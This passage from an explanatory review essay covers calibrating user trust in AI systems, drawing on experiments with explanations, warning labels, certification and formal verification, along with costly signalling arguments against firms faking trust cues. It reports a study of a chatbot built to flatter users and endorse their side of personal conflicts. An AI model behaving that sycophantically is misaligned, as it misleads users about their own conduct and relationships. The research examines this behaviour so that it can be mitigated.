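Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong, which supports the low rating for Eric. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, which is what a warranted cue should do. (In the top row, people agreed more with wrong answers because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

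Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half. Participants agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers whose explanations had contradictions and 83.3 percent of the others. Because the contradictions arose naturally and in so few explanations, something else about those questions might account for the difference.

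Few participants examined the sources closely, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but ignored them. People who clicked still usually answered incorrectly, even though the sources were mostly accurate.

Whether sources or explanations lead to more correct answers depends on the model's accuracy. When Theta was right half the time, participants answered about 53 percent of questions correctly with sources alone and 48 percent with explanations alone. If Theta were right 90 percent of the time, as a current model might be, and people agreed with it at the same rates, they would answer about 69 percent correctly with sources and 72 percent with explanations, even though explanations encourage more overreliance.

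Liao and Sundar also recommend giving people performance information when they first use a system, because first impressions tend to last. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) varied such an introduction for 418 people in the UK, who then rated 15 outputs from an AI that looks for melanoma in skin images. One group saw no example outputs beforehand. A second saw examples in which the AI was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer.

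The group that learned of this weakness trusted the outputs more than the group that saw no examples, with mean trust of 0.73 versus 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The warning itself may not have caused the difference, since the group that received it did not trust the AI significantly more than the groups that saw only examples.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. Each participant rated one of five sets of cases. The choice of set explained about 31 percent of the variation in how well trust was calibrated, and the introduction added about 3 percent. But they measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust and the AI's performance, usually on the set that person saw. Someone who rated every output 0.7 would be close to the AI's performance on one set and far from it on another, without noticing any difference between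 the sets. The choice of set explained only about 6 percent of the variation in trust itself.

The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, though they could not reliably estimate how it changed over time. Participants never learned which outputs were correct, so a lack of improvement would fit the results of Jones and colleagues.

### Why trust and reliance need separate measures

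A cue can change what people think of a system without changing the system's effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners. The first stated only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might validate users even when they were wrong, and the third also stated that such validation harms relationships and well-being.

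The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the warning and the kind of trust. Neither warning reliably changed how much participants thought they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced participants' belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as the smallest reduction in trust. The margins of error also include a reduction of 0.15, the smallest effect of interest the researchers had set in advance. The evidence is clearer on making amends, where the strongest warning had an estimated effect close to zero. Overall, the warnings had a small effect on trust and probably no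 more than a small effect on the chatbot's influence.

The study also can't show whether the warnings calibrate trust, because every participant used the same sycophantic chatbot. A warning that reduced trust in honest and sycophantic chatbots alike would have produced the same results. Even so, a researcher who measured only trust would have judged the warnings a modest success and missed how little they helped people's decisions about their conflicts.

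Liao's 2025 talk, *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, focuses on reliance, the observable act of adopting an AI output. Reliance is appropriate when people adopt the good outputs and reject the rest. When the correct answers are known, overreliance can be measured as the share of wrong outputs that people agree with, and underreliance as the share of correct outputs that they reject. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants agreed with 82.8 percent of Theta's wrong answers when it gave explanations alone.

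However, some of them would have chosen the same wrong answer without Theta. Liao describes another measure that accounts for this. People first answer alone, and researchers then count how often those who disagreed with the AI switch to its answer.

A simple model that Liao presents shows how two people with equal trust can rely on a system differently. Let *m* be a person's estimate of the probability that the AI is right, and *h* their estimate of the probability that they themselves are right. A correct decision brings a reward *R* and a wrong one a loss *L*. The expected value of each choice is:

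- Relying on the AI: *mR* − (1 − *m*)*L*
- Not relying on it: *hR* − (1 − *h*)*L*

Subtracting one from the other gives (*m* − *h*)(*R* + *L*), so a person should rely on the AI whenever *m* is greater than *h*. Suppose Eric and Jessie both think HealthChecker is right 80 percent of the time. Eric should follow it if he gives himself a 40 percent chance of identifying his illness, but Jessie should not if she gives herself a 90 percent chance. Even if a cue calibrated their trust in the app perfectly, either of them could still rely on it too much or too little by misjudging their own ability.

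Liao adds that the stakes can influence reliance by changing the rewards and losses. In this version of the model, though, *R* and *L* affect how much the choice matters but not which choice is better. The stakes could change the decision if, for example, people expected more blame for a mistake they made by following an AI's advice than for one they made on their own.

Language models make reliance harder to measure, because users can edit a draft, accept part of it or take only an idea from it. People may also disagree about whether an output is good. Liao gives the example of a job applicant who uses a language model to write a cover letter. The applicant wants it to be persuasive, the employer wants it to be true, and rival applicants want the competition to be fair.

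Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibration makes sense only for well-defined problems with known correct answers. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as the shorter one, and the hiker takes it. But that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but the decision also depended on shelter, and perhaps on whether to turn back.

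## Costly cues, deception and the duties of designers

Most of the problems so far arise when honest designers choose their cues badly. A dishonest company is harder to deal with, because checking a cue for relevance and calibration offers no protection against lies. A false accuracy figure of 95 percent will mislead users who have learned to judge a system by its accuracy more than those who ignore such figures. The truthfulness condition rules out the false figure, but a company that intends to deceive will ignore the condition. Liao and Sundar therefore look for a way to discourage companies from faking cues.

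### Expensive cues

Liao and Sundar draw on costly signalling theory, which biologists and economists use to explain why some signals stay honest even when the sender could gain by lying. A peacock's heavy tail, for example, can be reliable evidence of health if a sick bird could not survive with one. Liao and Sundar conclude that the AI industry should favour *expensive trustworthiness cues*. Expense here means "any investment that a creator must make" to present a cue believably, including time and infrastructure. Displaying an accuracy figure takes little investment, while providing a user-friendly explanation takes more. Their other examples of expensive cues are successful audits, endorsements, thorough documentation, certificates from established review boards and customization features.

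In step 4 of the HealthChecker example, the designers ask their team how much each cue would cost to develop or obtain. They then plot these costs against their earlier ratings of how likely each cue is to calibrate the trust of Eric, the patient, and Jessie, the doctor.

| Cue | Expense to the team | Calibration: Eric | Calibration: Jessie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested diagnosis | Low: the model already produces it | Low | High |
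| Performance metrics | Low: they come from development | Medium | Medium |
| Explanation of the diagnosis | Higher: it needs interface work | Low | High |
| Documentation | Higher: it takes time to write and needs a review board | High | High |
| Customization | High | Medium-high | Medium |
| Doctors' ratings | High | High | Not applicable |

The designers look for cues that do well on both scales and that they have the resources to provide. They need both scales because the explanation, for example, is costlier than the performance metrics but less likely to calibrate Eric's trust. Liao and Sundar expect the ratings and the customization feature to give the app an advantage over similar products. They recommend doing this analysis during planning and repeating it as the team learns more about its users.

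### When a cost separates honest firms from dishonest ones

A signal's high cost makes it honest only if the cost deters untrustworthy firms but not trustworthy ones. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to a firm, and a certificate costs a trustworthy firm 6 but an untrustworthy one 14, because the untrustworthy firm would have to rebuild its model to pass. The trustworthy firm gains 4 by getting the certificate, while the untrustworthy firm would lose 4, so only the trustworthy firm gets it and users can tell the two apart. If the certificate costs both firms 6, both gain 4 and both get it. Each has then spent 6 on a certificate that doesn't help users tell them apart.

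The signal must therefore cost an untrustworthy firm more than it would gain from being trusted, and cost a trustworthy firm less than it would gain. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), which models networks of AI agents that advertise their abilities, reaches a similar condition, that honest and dishonest providers can be told apart exactly when sustaining an exaggerated claim costs more than the claim brings in.

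The value of trust matters as much as the cost. If trust were worth 20, the untrustworthy firm would gain 6 by paying 14, and the certificate would no longer separate the firms. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) models an online market with a similar threshold. Above it, some low-quality sellers vouch for themselves just as high-quality sellers do, though third-party certification may still separate the two groups. A cue that works in a small market may therefore become unreliable when more money is at stake.

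Liao and Sundar correctly say that costly signalling theory favours signals that senders with less of a quality could not afford. But they define expense to include any investment, which leaves out the difference in cost between senders that the theory depends on. A dishonest company could build HealthChecker's customization feature for the same cost as an honest one. Long documentation takes time to write whether or not it is true, and inventing test results takes less work than running tests. An audit is more promising, if the auditor rejects poor models.

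A more generous reading is that the investment has to make the cue believable, which may take more work when the claim is false. But the HealthChecker team rates only what each cue would cost an honest company. To know whether a cue deters deception, the team would also have to ask what faking it would cost a company with a worse model.

A cue that costs every firm the same can still deter dishonest firms if they gain less from trust. A company whose users soon notice its bad diagnoses might earn only 5 before they leave, so it would not pay 6 to win them over. But this works only if users notice the errors. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a record of bad advice reduced an AI assistant's influence only when people learned the correct answers.

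Liao and Sundar concede that expensive cues could marginalize small businesses, and they call for a more nuanced account of how expense relates to a firm's resources and gains. For example, a small, honest firm that would gain only 4 from being trusted cannot justify a certificate that costs it 6, while a large, dishonest firm that would gain 20 can justify paying 14 for one, so users would trust the dishonest firm.

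One possible remedy is tiered certification. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) uses a four-level certificate for sustainable buildings as its model. An AI system that did well on safety and transparency but lacked long-term evidence could earn an entry-level certificate. This would help small firms only if the entry level were cheaper, and users only if they understood that it offered less assurance.

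### Whether users respond

Signalling also depends on the audience. If users ignore the certificate, an honest firm spends 6 and gains nothing.

In *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues cite Liao and Sundar's argument and test an especially costly cue. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has some property for every possible input, such as never recommending a risky portfolio to a cautious investor. The researchers asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. (The abstract mistakenly gives the sum as €10,000.) Some participants had a human adviser. The others had an AI adviser with either a formal proof, a certificate from the German testing organization TÜV, or no information about its quality.

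| Adviser | Mean trust (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust and investment did not differ significantly across the three AI advisers. Tausch and colleagues see the higher median for the verified adviser as a hint of an effect, but individual investments varied so much that chance could easily explain it. The proof made people feel they understood the adviser better, although it gave them little information about how the adviser worked.

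The investment's reported performance had a much larger effect. Participants who read that it had gained 10 percent a year trusted the adviser 1.25 standard deviations more than those who read that it had lost 3 percent a year. The effect was this large even though the researchers told participants that market conditions had contributed. A single investment result is weaker evidence of an adviser's quality than a proof that it follows its client's instructions, but easier to understand.

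The study may underestimate the effects of certificates and proofs. Participants with the certified adviser read that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, and those with the verified adviser read that the proof did not ensure that its processes were appropriate. The researchers explained formal verification only briefly, and no participants risked real money.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) also found that certification seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution issuing the seal. Participants most wanted verification, even though they understood verification seals the least.

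Other researchers have found clearer effects. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 people in Switzerland how much they would trust an AI in one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They then introduced a certification label and asked again. On a scale from 0 to 100, mean trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes uses. But everyone saw the label and answered questions about its importance before the second rating, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

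De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, reduced this problem by comparing separate groups. Labels increased trust in fictional AI systems in three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 people. The increase was between 0.8 and 1 point on a seven-point scale in the smallest and largest experiments. But in the largest, the comparison group read that their system had *not* received a label, so part of the difference may be distrust of a system that seemed to lack something. Participants who saw a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less, which adds to the worry about small firms that cannot afford certification.

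Another of their results fits poorly with the theory of costly cues. In the second experiment, a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust by about half a point more than a label without the list, although the list costs almost nothing to print and no real audit backed either label. Even a single word may have some effect. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for AI in cars that used one word or the other. The "trustworthy" group rated the AI as more benevolent and easier to use, but the groups did not differ on the other 11 measures, so these differences could be due to chance.

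These experiments suggest that users sometimes respond to labels, but not that they respond to the labels' cost. The issuer seems to matter more. In *How to Certify AI*, a study of 203 people in Germany, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) found that the choice of certifying organization affected perceived trustworthiness the most, while self-certification had a negligible effect. Practitioners may be less demanding. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 of them for *Bridging the Communication Gap* and found mixed views on whether companies should certify themselves. Users' preference for outside certifiers makes sense if those certifiers reject bad models, and it is another reason to doubt the high rating that HealthChecker's designers gave their own board's certificate.

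Users can still misunderstand what an independent certifier has checked. The label that Scharowski and colleagues used covers security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". Only 2 of the 12 people they interviewed understood "fair user interaction" as the label defined it. Some interviewees also warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

### When polished text becomes cheap

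A cue can also lose its value by becoming easier to fake. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that this has happened to good writing. Polished prose used to require education and editing, so readers could treat it as imperfect evidence of competence. People can now produce it with almost no effort by using generative AI.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models how AI assistance can help low-quality senders imitate high-quality ones. In some conditions the high-quality sender saves less by using AI and continues to work without it. In the earlier example, suppose AI reduces the trustworthy firm's cost from 6 to 5 and the untrustworthy firm's from 14 to 7. Trust is still worth 10, so both firms send the signal and users can no longer tell them apart. Thorough documentation, which Liao and Sundar called expensive in 2022, is vulnerable to this kind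 of imitation. An independent test of the model is less vulnerable, because better writing does not help a bad model pass.

Zhang and colleagues propose that readers judge a text by a display of the evidence for its claims instead of by its style. They also start from costly signalling, though they did not design their study as a test of MATCH. Each of their 81 participants read three short texts, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated how factual each was from 0 to 10. Some texts were true and others were fluent fabrications, including one about a fictional "Hua Dynasty". One text had no label, one had a "Made with AI" banner, and one had a sidebar that showed how many of its claims were verified.

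| What came with the text | Mean rating if true | Mean rating if fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.78 | 6.28 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 |
| Evidence sidebar | 8.08 | 3.93 |

Without a label, participants could not tell truth from fabrication. The sidebar produced a gap of 4.15 points, or 1.82 standard deviations. But the researchers set the sidebar to indicate strong evidence for every true text and none for every fabricated one. The result shows that people will follow an indicator that is always right, but not how they would respond to one that makes mistakes. The sidebar also appeared with only one fabricated text, about matcha, which may account for some of the gap.

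The working version makes many mistakes. It searches the web for support for each claim, and lowers the score if the AI contradicts itself when answering the same question five times. Zhang and colleagues tried it on 200 AI-generated answers, 41 of which another AI model had judged wrong. Its AUC was 0.535, meaning it would score a right answer above a wrong one about 53.5 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The web search alone had an AUC of 0.47, and the researchers note that there can be plenty of support online for a popular misconception.

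The check took 17 to 26 seconds per answer, but longer answers took longer to check whether or not they were true. The time taken therefore does not distinguish true answers from fabricated ones, just as a cost that is equal for both firms does not distinguish between them.

### Who should do the work

Liao and Sundar assign duties to the industry as well as to individual creators. They want it to regulate how companies use cues, and to support audits, reviews and outside oversight that provide evidence about a model. They would like researchers to study cues in natural settings, because users may know they should check something but rarely do. The paper gives regulators a role but does not propose specific rules.

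Suppose a cue costs every firm 6, and a regulator catches 40 percent of the firms that fake it and fines them 20 each. The expected fine is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so faking the cue costs an untrustworthy firm 14 on average, while an honest firm still pays 6. The fine lets the cue separate honest firms from untrustworthy ones without making it more expensive for small, honest firms.

Such a rule works only if someone can detect the fakes. *AI Certification* (2021) argues that a certificate informs people only while the symbol stays closely tied to what it stands for, and that certifiers must therefore keep it up to date. It also says that methods for evaluating AI systems accurately enough are at an early stage.

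Liao and Sundar also suggest helping users directly, by training them to assess a system with a checklist and to recognise irrelevant cues and unfounded heuristics. They also suggest independent tools that reveal information a company has hidden or played down. Their precedents come from web search. Schwarz and Morris added information to search results, such as other users' visiting patterns, and Yamamoto and Tanaka built a system that scored websites for trustworthiness and reordered the results.

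One objection is that measures to improve users' understanding, as Tausch and colleagues write, "inherently shift the burden of making the right judgments to the user". A US government report, NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), says that those who release AI systems should bear the burden of proving that the systems perform as claimed.

The objection is stronger against training than against tools. Training takes time and motivation, which Liao and Sundar say many users lack, and most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues opened none of the sources they were given. A tool can do the checking for users, but they then have to judge the tool, and a sidebar based on the metric that Zhang and colleagues tested would look convincing while being right little more often than chance. The objection is a reason to put audits and enforcement first, since these can protect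 a patient like Eric even if he never learns to assess an AI system. It does not refute Liao and Sundar, who present training and tools as an addition to the duties of creators.
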